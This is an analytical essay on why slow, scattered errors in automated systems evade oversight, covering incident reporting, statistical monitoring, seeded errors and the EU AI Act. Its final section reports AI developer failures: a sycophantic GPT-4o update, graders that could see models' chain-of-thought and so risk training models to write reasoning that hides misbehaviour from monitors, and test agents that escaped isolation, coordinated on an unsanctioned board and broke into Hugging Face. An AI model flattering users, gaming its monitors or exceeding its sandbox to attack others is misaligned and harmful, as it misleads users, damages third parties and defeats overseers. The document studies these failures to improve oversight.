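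In the slow version, each hospital treats 40 of these patients a year and expects four of them to die. The software adds an average of 0.4 deaths, while chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about two. No hospital could detect the problem from its own figures. If someone combined the records of all 50, the extra deaths would stand out more clearly from the usual variation (one standard deviation):

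| Time since the error began | Expected deaths | Extra deaths | Usual variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 years | 400 | 40 | 19 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

After about two years, an analyst who knew the expected death rate would have reason to suspect a problem, but still could not tell which 40 of the 440 patients had died because of the software.

The slow deaths would be easy to trace if a log identified every fatal dose. If someone read the log regularly, the first case would probably come to light within weeks, and the hospitals could stop using the software long before it had killed 100 people. To keep the total harm equal, this comparison assumes that nobody opens the log for five years. The hospitals would then learn in one morning that the software had killed 100 patients, and who they were. The deaths would be as scattered as before, but the families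 could sue and journalists could report them as one story. The pressure to change how people oversee the software would probably be nearly as strong as after 100 deaths in a day.

If the 100 deaths still occurred in one hospital on one day, but no evidence linked them to the software, investigators would arrive within hours. They might suspect an infection or a contaminated drug, and the hospital might reform its pharmacy while continuing to trust the software. The deaths would attract plenty of attention but would not improve oversight of the software unless the investigation eventually found the true cause.

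On these guesses, traceability does more to produce a redesign, while concentration helps mainly by making people look for the cause. The AIDS and Dutch cases suggest that concentration matters more than that. Experts already knew about both problems, but politicians responded more strongly to the death of one particular person. Slow medical errors may be hard to address for the same reason. Even a good statistical study may show only that about 100 people died, without identifying any of them, so no family would know it had reason to complain.

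### Change without a disaster

Officials sometimes respond to gradual evidence. Human cases of avian flu accumulated so slowly in the 2000s that policymakers had time to prepare for a pandemic that never came. DeLeo and colleagues report that policymakers reconsidered how government agencies would manage a public health emergency and revised important vaccine liability laws. The FAA's 2013 notice on manual flying likewise drew on data from ordinary flights.

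These cases show that concentrated harm is not always necessary, but they depend on somebody counting the incidents. Doctors could diagnose and report cases of avian flu, and aircraft record how pilots fly them, but nobody can count an error that no one has recognised. Even when numbers exist, officials may ignore them. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, notes that changes in statistics often go ignored, and that interest groups and agencies use the figures to promote policies they already favour. A small group of patients or benefit claimants may have no such organisation to use the figures on their behalf.

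DeLeo and colleagues suggest that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, because a rapid rise in an indicator can attract attention much as a sudden disaster does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people seemed to pay more attention to milestones such as 100,000 deaths than to each new case. Publishing a running total of the harm from a slow error might therefore attract some of the attention that a sudden event would, but only if that harm can be counted.

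Lawsuits and audits can also force change, as Horizon, Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings showed, but they took years and often produced compensation before better oversight. Both also depend on someone being able to trace the harm to its source. People with a false debt had a letter naming the organisation and the sum, which they could check against their own records, but a patient whose risk of death rose from 10 to 11 percent gets no such letter. Auditors can find this kind of harm without a complaint if they have access to the records and a reason to look.

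### Disasters that lead to the wrong change

Sudden failures create less pressure to redesign oversight than the argument implies. In the University of Colorado Denver's account, Desai warned that managers may respond to a failure by firing people instead of learning from it. According to strategy+business, he and Madsen argued that scapegoating can severely limit later improvement. Dismissing the operator after an accident is a visible response, but the next operator may face the same misleading display.

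Organisations may also respond with more technology. Ong and colleagues say it took decades of accident investigations and persistent advocacy for policymakers and aircraft manufacturers to accept that safety required investment in people as well as machines. New technology that works can prevent a repeat of the same accident but still leave people less prepared for a different one.

Laws passed after disasters may reflect little learning. DeLeo and colleagues note that many of them give more money to existing institutions, and that school shootings attract great attention but seldom lead to policy change. They also cite research finding that accumulated experience of a problem can create an opportunity for reform, while single events tend not to. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, for example, only after its second crash.

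All this narrows the gap between how much redesign sudden and slow failures lead to, but does not close it. Blaming the wrong person after a crash does not show that slow failures lead to as much redesign as sudden ones.

### Missing cases and uneven comparisons

Slow errors that people correct early rarely become famous, so histories of slow failure contain few of them and probably make oversight look worse than it is. The Patriot battery at Dhahran was nearly such a case, since the corrected software arrived one day after the attack. If it had arrived two days earlier, the clock drift might have been remembered, if at all, as an error fixed in a routine update.

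Errors that nobody discovers are also missing from the record, and their absence makes oversight look better than it is. No one knows which group is larger. Airliner crashes, by contrast, almost always enter the record, whatever happens afterwards. Well-known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often slow and sudden failures lead to reform.

The known cases also differ in more than speed. Aviation has permanent investigators who are separate from the airlines, while the Post Office investigated its own sub-postmasters. Crash victims attract immediate sympathy, but people accused of fraud may have to prove their innocence first. A crash costs an airline money, whereas the Post Office took in money from false debts. Any of these differences could explain a slow response, even if the slowness of the error had no effect.

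A fairer comparison would use one regulator and one industry. In 2013, following the Colgan crash, the FAA issued a binding rule on stall training. The same year, following a gradual increase in recorded errors, it issued a notice that only encouraged airlines to let pilots practise manual flying. The sudden failure produced the stronger measure. But the crash killed 50 people, Congress had ordered the FAA to finish the rule, and nobody knows how many deaths the decline in manual flying had caused. The comparison is therefore limited by unequal harm, and it covers only one pair of cases.

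### Which premises hold

The premise that redesign needs the attention of someone with authority is secure, though attention does not guarantee reform. There is reasonable evidence that people respond more to harm than to danger and more to visible failures than to apparent successes. The evidence that people act only when harm is concentrated is weaker, because avian flu and the FAA's flight data prompted action without a disaster. There is less direct research on traceability, but the thought experiment and the false debt cases both suggest that it matters a great deal.

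Some slow errors do scattered, untraceable harm, but others don't. The errors on the Patriot and the Royal Majesty both grew slowly, yet each ended in an event whose cause investigators could trace. It is safer to claim that the pressure to redesign oversight is weaker when an error's harm stays scattered to the end, however quickly the error develops.

The premise about declining skill is the least certain. The best field evidence, from colonoscopy, does not establish that AI caused the decline or that the doctors had lost skill. Overseers may also lose skill because a machine normally works well, which would leave them equally unprepared for a sudden failure. If skill fades, a slow error could last longer and do more harm because fewer people inside the organisation could find it. That would not by itself make outsiders less willing to act once they knew about the error.

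Slow errors plausibly create less pressure to redesign oversight when the harm is scattered and nobody counts it, but no study has compared slow and sudden failures with the same total harm. Slowness probably has some effect of its own, because people adjust to gradual change and officials find old errors embarrassing to admit. Researchers could test this by following every error found at a group of similar organisations, including errors corrected within days, and recording how each organisation learned of the error, how much harm the error did and what changed afterwards.

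## Reporting, monitoring and testing that expose slow errors

When an error does scattered harm, years may pass before a crash, court ruling or scandal forces anyone to act. Feedback mechanisms are routine processes that reveal errors to people who can correct them, without waiting for such an event. A mechanism is more likely to expose a slow error if it compares the system's output with the truth, combines cases that look unremarkable individually, and gets the result to someone with the authority to act while overseers can still do the work themselves.

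A mechanism can pass one of these tests and fail another. An appeal in Michigan checked a fraud finding against the claimant's real circumstances but settled only that claimant's case. The Israeli recordings of the Patriot's drift combined many readings and reached engineers who could correct the software, but the correction reached Dhahran a day late.

### Aviation's reports and flight data

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA then created a national confidential reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

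NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. That protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards* describes a proposal by researchers at MIT and elsewhere to encourage reports of unsafe health AI with the same kind of "limited immunity". Clinicians often fear reporting medical errors, partly because they could lose their licences. The researchers also want an independent body, modelled on the NTSB, to audit health AI that malfunctions.

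Confidential reports help analysts see when the same confusion occurs at several airlines. But pilots can report only what they noticed. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, would have had nothing to report until their ship ran aground. The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to write them, so it can rise without any increase in danger.

Flight-data monitoring can find errors that nobody noticed. An airline regularly downloads the data its aircraft record, and software checks every flight for breaches of set limits, such as an approach flown too fast. A pilot probably wouldn't report one slightly fast approach, but data from thousands of flights can show whether such approaches are becoming more common. The European Union requires this monitoring for larger airliners, while in the United States it is voluntary. Airlines usually restrict access to the crew's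 identity so that the results lead to training instead of punishment.

Monitoring software compares flight data with limits that somebody chose in advance, which only partly substitutes for checking against the truth. If no one programmes the software to count minutes of manual flying, the data won't show that pilots have stopped practising. The FAA could not say in 2016 how often pilots flew by hand, probably less because recordings were lacking than because no one had assembled them for that purpose.

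### What reports on medical AI leave out

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have a narrower duty to report, and patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. The paper argues that it is unclear how well MAUDE captures the problems these devices tend to have.

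Few AI medical devices appear in adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers every AI device the agency cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. It found reported adverse events for 5.2 percent of them and recalls for 5.8 percent, both lower than the rates for other devices cleared by the same route. The low rates may mean that AI devices are safer, since a program that reads scans cannot break inside a patient, but they may also mean that people fail to connect the harm with the program. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may learn of it a year later and have no reason to suspect either.

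The same study found that most of the cleared devices had no published information on the design or timing of the studies behind them. Safety risks were reported for only 6.1 percent. A hospital can't tell whether a device has become less accurate if it doesn't know how accurate the device was at the start.

How people classify reports can also hide a decline in a device's performance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched reports to AI devices by name and sorted them into 27 broad types of problem. One type covers problems with both ordinary software and AI, so a frozen screen and a model that has begun to misread scans could be counted together.

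The FDA has begun to ask for more than reports of single events. Draft guidance from 2025, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale, to help them "identify and respond to changes in performance". Monitoring of this kind would be much more useful than MAUDE for answering the question about combining cases, but the draft recommendation is not binding.

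### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its oversight duties to "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it.

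Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's other duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| Provision | Systems listed by use, such as hiring | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, design for oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
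| Article 26, competent overseers | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73, incident reports | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Incident-reporting duties appear to have taken effect before the oversight duties, but the earlier start may have little practical effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended dates, which also postpone the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A provider could reasonably question whether it must report incidents involving high-risk systems before those rules apply.

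Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Act's main duties begin, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A change in the people a model assesses can make it less accurate without changing its design, so a private lender could keep using such a model for years without any of these duties.

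### Would a gradual decline trigger a report?

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. A provider has to report such a drop only if it leads to one of those harms.

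The system for deciding benefit claims discussed earlier gradually loses 8 points of accuracy over two years, which would presumably count as a significant drop. A claimant who wrongly loses a few weeks' money has probably not suffered serious harm to health or property. The nearest category is fundamental rights, but the draft limits that to significant interference on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender. The provider may well have to report the extra errors if they fall on one ethnic group, but may not have to if they fall evenly on everyone.

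The requirement for a causal link creates a different difficulty. Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. In the earlier example, drug-dosing software added 100 deaths to the 1,000 that hospitals expected. For any one of the 1,100 patients, the probability that the software caused the death is:

100 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 9 percent

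No single death can be shown to be more likely than not the result of the software. A provider might still have to report a statistical finding that the software had killed people, because the definition requires only that a malfunction lead to the death of "a person", not that the person be identified. The draft's stated purposes include early warning of harmful patterns, which supports this reading, but none of its medical examples involves a pattern that appears only in statistics.

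A provider normally has no more than 15 days to report an incident, or 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The reporting period starts when someone becomes aware of the incident, so it never starts for an error that nobody has recognised.

For AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and EU medical-device law governs other incidents. That law defines an incident to include "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device. It also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could affect whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. This rule suits slow errors better because it covers small cases in aggregate, but someone must still recognise each case as an incident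 first.

Article 72 of the AI Act may do more than Article 73 to expose slow errors. It requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which could reveal a decline before anybody was seriously hurt. The 2026 amendments dropped a planned compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so it remains uncertain how closely providers will have to monitor their systems.

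### How many cases it takes to see a decline

The Polish colonoscopy study, in which unaided detection fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, gives a realistic drop to look for. Suppose a hospital wants to compare two periods with a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed, and that notices a real drop of this size 80 percent of the time. With p₁ = 0.284 and p₂ = 0.224, the number of procedures it needs in each period is about:

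n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.2033 + 0.1738) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 822

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of noticing a drop. The Polish study had 795 and 648 procedures in its two periods, somewhat fewer than this calculation requires. Its 19 doctors averaged about 42 unassisted procedures each in the first three months. At that rate, one doctor would need almost five years to do enough procedures for one period, and another five before anyone could compare the two periods.

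### A chart that adds up small signs

Industrial inspectors use a cumulative-sum chart to detect problems without waiting for the end of a fixed period. The chart keeps a running total that rises when a result is more likely under the feared error rate than under the normal one, and falls when it is less likely. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good results cannot hide a later decline. When the total reaches a threshold, someone investigates.

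What follows is an illustration, and no hospital is known to have used these settings. The step for each procedure is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at 22.4 percent than at 28.4:

No adenoma found: ln(0.776 ÷ 0.716) ≈ +0.0805

Adenoma found: ln(0.224 ÷ 0.284) ≈ −0.2373

At the normal rate the total tends to drift down by 0.00978 per procedure, and at the lower rate it drifts up by 0.00928. For a threshold h, two standard approximations give the average number of procedures before an alarm:

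After the drop: (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.00928

With no drop: (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.00978

| Threshold | Procedures before the drop raises an alarm | Procedures between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 220 | about 1,600 |
| 4 | about 325 | about 5,100 |
| 5 | about 430 | about 14,600 |

The four Polish centres together did about 265 unassisted procedures a month before they had AI. With a chart of their combined results and a threshold of 4, they could expect an alarm about five weeks after a sudden drop, and a false alarm roughly every 19 months. A chart for one average doctor would take nearly two years to detect the same drop. But if only one of the 19 doctors got worse by six points, the combined rate would fall by about a third of a point, and the combined chart would probably not show it.

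The chart's figure of 325 procedures is an average, whereas the earlier test gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. The chart also assumes that the hospital already knows its normal rate. For both reasons, the lower figure does not make the chart two and a half times as good as the test. A first period of 795 procedures estimates the normal rate only to within about three points either way, which is half the size of the drop. A hospital that set its baseline too low could miss a real decline.

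A gradual decline also delays the alarm. On average, the total starts to climb only when the detection rate falls below about 25.3 percent. If the rate fell by half a percentage point a month, it would take six months to reach that level, and the alarm would usually come some time later. A hospital could set the chart to detect a smaller drop, but this would mean a longer wait or more false alarms.

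The chart also measures how often doctors find adenomas, not how many they miss. If younger patients began attending, the rate would fall even if the doctors' skill had not changed. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and someone must be assigned to do it. In examples from Gaube and colleagues, clinical safety officers watch the AI for drift, a compliance officer can order retraining, and front-line radiologists have a channel to the senior radiologists who audit decisions.

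Results from AI-assisted procedures could look steady while doctors' unaided skill declined. To monitor that skill, a hospital has to have doctors do some procedures without AI. Ong and colleagues suggest quotas of unaided work, which would provide a benchmark for both the doctor and the AI. They also suggest tracking how often the two agree. Agreement is easy to record but hard to interpret, because it rises both when the AI improves and when the doctor stops thinking independently.

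### Random audits

An auditor who picks cases at random can find errors that no one has complained about. In Michigan, this would have needed only a small sample. The later review reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and a random sample of 100 of those findings would probably have given an estimate between 78 and 92 percent.

Finding rare errors by random sampling requires far larger samples. If a system gets one case in a thousand wrong, an auditor must examine about 3,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. Auditors can check more cases where errors seem likely, but they also need to check some at random, or they will find only the kinds of error they expected.

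Auditors also need independent evidence. In Michigan, where quarterly averages had misled the investigators too, auditors would have had to check payslips or call the employer, which takes time.

People can disagree about what counts as an error even when the evidence is available. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They compared 565 notes with the transcripts of 142 consultations, some recorded and some written by the researchers. On one telephone call, the clinician explained that they could not examine the patient, yet the note included physical examination findings describing the rash. A busy doctor could easily sign such a note because it looks complete.

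The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to propose errors in the notes. They then told a panel of Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to reject any proposed error it could defensibly refute, with a third model breaking ties. Under this strict standard, 31.3 percent of notes contained at least one verified failure. The researchers then reviewed a sample of the proposed errors again, changing only the reviewing model's instructions. The model confirmed 9.3 percent of them under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one.

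A physician who is one of the paper's authors upheld 20 of 21 errors that the panel had accepted, and also judged nine important-looking errors it had rejected to be genuine. The errors in the strict count are therefore credible, but the count leaves out real failures. Anyone tracking a system's error rate over several years has to keep the standard fixed or re-review old cases whenever it changes. Otherwise, a change in the review instructions could look like a sudden collapse in the system's performance or hide a slow decline.

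### Planting known errors

A seeded error is one that a tester plants in ordinary work to see whether the overseer catches it. Airports do this with threat-image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real bag and the screener has to mark it. The machine records the result and tells the screener either that the marked threat was artificial or that they missed one. The test doesn't require anyone to carry a weapon through the airport.

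The method does well on the four questions. The tester knows the right answer, the computer adds up the results, supervisors receive them, and a falling score can prompt retraining before a real bomb appears. The method also gives screeners practice and makes targets less rare, which could reduce their tendency to miss rare ones.

The best evidence for that benefit comes from laboratory experiments that Wolfe and other researchers published in 2007. Several remedies for missing rare targets failed, but short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep reporting targets after targets became rare and the feedback stopped. The bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target, not better at telling one from clutter, so screeners trained this way should also stop more innocent bags.

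Evidence from airports is less encouraging. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports had used threat-image projection for years. The tests covered searches of passengers as well as bags, so they don't measure the effect of the projected images. But they do show that good practice with those images is not enough to establish that a checkpoint works.

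Supervisors also need many planted errors to judge one person. Detecting a drop in a reviewer's detection rate from 80 to 60 percent, at the same 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, takes about 80 planted errors in each period. A reviewer who checks 50 items a day, with a planted error in one of every hundred, would take 160 working days to see that many. Hofer and Schwaninger, who studied the airport data in 2005, recommended combining results over enough images and using a large library of threats that represents those screeners need to find.

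The most serious weakness of planting errors is probably an unrepresentative library of examples. Screeners may learn to recognise the inserted pictures, and frequent practice with familiar guns may do little to help them spot an unfamiliar bomb. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks, people caught the refund defect far more often than the one that merged gym classes. A company that planted only the first kind would overestimate its reviewers' ability to catch defects. Gan and Gan therefore advise planting the kinds of error that the organisation needs people to detect.

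Fox and colleagues' audit, which tested scribes rather than people, also suggests that invented tests can mislead. The researchers wrote some consultations to include details that scribes tend to mishandle. Only 18.3 percent of the resulting notes had a verified failure, compared with 43.4 percent of notes from recorded British consultations and 28.3 percent from American ones. The written consultations may have been easier in other ways, but a buyer who relied on them would have underestimated how often the products failed.

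Testers can reduce this problem by planting past errors that caused harm or took a long time to find, but this leaves out errors that no one has discovered. They must also remove every planted error after the test. A defect left in released software, or a false dose left in a live patient record, could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

Planted errors also add work. If one item in a thousand contains a real error, planting an error in one of every hundred makes errors about eleven times as common, but they still appear in only 1.1 percent of items. In Wolfe and colleagues' 2005 experiment, people missed 30 percent of targets when targets appeared at about that rate. An organisation may have to choose between planting many more errors and accepting that planted errors measure performance without improving it much.

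### Taking the automation away

Ong and colleagues also propose unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI, to assess whether clinicians can work safely without it. They cite no trial of such breaks in medicine. A surprise break could still help distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor who does well on an announced test but badly when the AI is suddenly turned off probably has the skill but has stopped using it fully. One who does badly on both may need retraining.

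Breaks from automation can also reveal work that people did not know the machine was doing. AccComp's accountants could not list the functions they needed until they had lost the software. A trial month of manual accounts, with the old program still available, might have shown that the program was allocating the depreciation differences. A written exam would probably have missed this, because no one knew to ask about it.

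Short breaks are a poor way to measure individual doctors, though. In 20 colonoscopies, a doctor with a detection rate of 28.4 percent would find adenomas in 5.7 patients on average, and one with a rate of 22.4 percent in 4.5. Chance easily produces a larger difference. Patients may also lose the benefit of the AI during the break. In the later Polish period, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred with AI than without it.

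Hospitals can avoid both problems by testing doctors on old recordings with known results. They can include many growths and repeat the test every year without harming patients. Gan and Gan calculate that a test also needs many clean cases. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ for their example organisation is about 0.25. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16, because clean cases contribute most of the uncertainty when the false-alarm rate is low. But watching a recording is different from steering a camera through the bowel, so a doctor could pass the test and still hurry past a similar growth in a patient.

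Switching the AI off is also the easiest kind of failure to notice. To learn how people respond to a silent failure, a tester has to seed an error by leaving the system running and suppressing a finding it would normally report, preferably on recorded cases.

### Testing the checker on its own

When people and automation work together, good overall results can hide a weakness in either. The easiest way to test a checker on its own is to give it an error it should always find. A software team could put a known flaw in a copy of its code each night and confirm that the scanner reports it. If the scanner has stopped analysing that part of the code, the team will find out by morning rather than when an attacker finds a real flaw.

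Passing shows that the scanner is running, but not that it is still good at finding the flaws in today's code. To test that, Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring the checker on new cases from current work, using answers established independently of it. A falling score can reveal, before anyone declares an outage, that the work has changed in ways the checker doesn't handle well. Most of the effort is the expert time needed to establish the correct answers.

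Testing people with the checker, people without it and the checker alone shows how well people and the checker work together. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers catch 50 percent of errors without the checker and should catch 91.1 percent with it if they use all its evidence. If a real team in that position caught only 80 percent at the same false-alarm rate, it would, by the same formula, be getting a little over half of what the checker could add. Reviewers might be deferring to the checker when they should disagree, or both might be relying on the same evidence. Part of the loss may also come from the checker's display, since a "pass" or "fail" gives reviewers less information than a score.

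## What AI developers changed after visible and hidden failures

AI developers test their models before release, try them on small groups of users and watch for complaints afterwards. In 2025 and 2026 several failures got past these checks. Some affected users or other companies directly, while others stayed inside the developers' own systems for months. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who largely decide what to disclose.

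### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

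The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

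The results of OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that impression was the only reason OpenAI had to hold back the update, so it went by the users' reactions and released it.

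The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people like it. Training had rewarded answers that users approved of, and the test then measured that same approval. An independent check would have had someone other than the flattered user judge whether the answer was good.

A week after the release, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even if the A/B results looked good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. These commitments would change human oversight as well as fix the model, because a tester's doubt could now stop a launch. However, they are statements of intent and don't show how the company has treated such doubts since.

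### Three bugs behind scattered complaints

On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's systems began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, where they got worse answers. The error affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that users began complaining in early August, but that their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the error began.

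By then there were two more bugs. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The other sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. Engineers had seen a similar problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the removal exposed a different fault that the workaround had been hiding. That fault came and went depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running.

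On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was balanced sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic began deploying a fix for it on 4 September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified all the causes and taken steps to address each.

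Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests would also have made it difficult to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the model passes 80 percent of test questions normally and 60 percent when a question goes to the wrong server:

0.8 percent misrouted: 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points lost

16 percent misrouted: 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points lost

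The sample-size formula used earlier for colonoscopy gives about 980,000 questions per period to detect the first drop and about 2,600 to detect the second. Even a test of that size would find nothing if its questions did not pass through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which addresses that weakness.

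The fault was more obvious to some users than it was in Anthropic's tests. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people got a run of bad answers. But Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the complaints harder to investigate. The company promised better tools for investigating complaints while protecting privacy, and evaluations that could more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one.

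### Graders that could see the reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This works less well if the grader, the program that scores the model's work during training, also has access to the reasoning. The model may then learn to write reasoning that earns a good score without changing its behaviour. The failure would not be visible, and the reasoning might even look better than before.

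In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The update reported that graders could see the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research. The same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

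Redwood Research argues that someone who inspected 100 random samples of what the graders received, and knew what to look for, would probably have found the larger error. The chance of seeing at least one exposed sample is:

8 percent exposed: 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98 percent

0.01 percent exposed: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent

The second line is an upper limit for the smaller error, which affected less than 0.01 percent of samples. Redwood suggests finding errors that rare by changing only the reasoning in many samples and checking whether the grade changes, which a computer can do at scale. The group estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks. It admits it is guessing about what happened inside Anthropic, where it imagines that many teams built training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking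 them all.

Redwood's analysis also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, since OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their bad intentions. OpenAI later disclosed that graders had seen its models' reasoning during some training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. The candid reasoning may therefore have been reasonable evidence that little damage had occurred, but it was weak evidence that the process for keeping reasoning from graders was working.

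Anthropic's problem continued in later models. A news item on Webull reports that the company's August 2026 risk report put the exposure at no less than 2.7 percent of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with new controls meant to bring it below 0.1 percent. Some of the models' training may have predated the April disclosure, so the figure does not necessarily mean a correction failed.

The August report also disclosed that safety filters had been off on platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models to help improve them. The gap lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web reported its scale in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Like the empty list from a failed code scanner, the lack of blocked messages could not reveal the gap, because a working filter also blocks nothing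 when it receives no dangerous requests.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. It still raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made other, unknown problems more likely. That inference is sensible because, if one safeguard can be off for eleven months without anyone noticing, the lack of reported problems with the others is weaker evidence that they work.

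### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was obvious to Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

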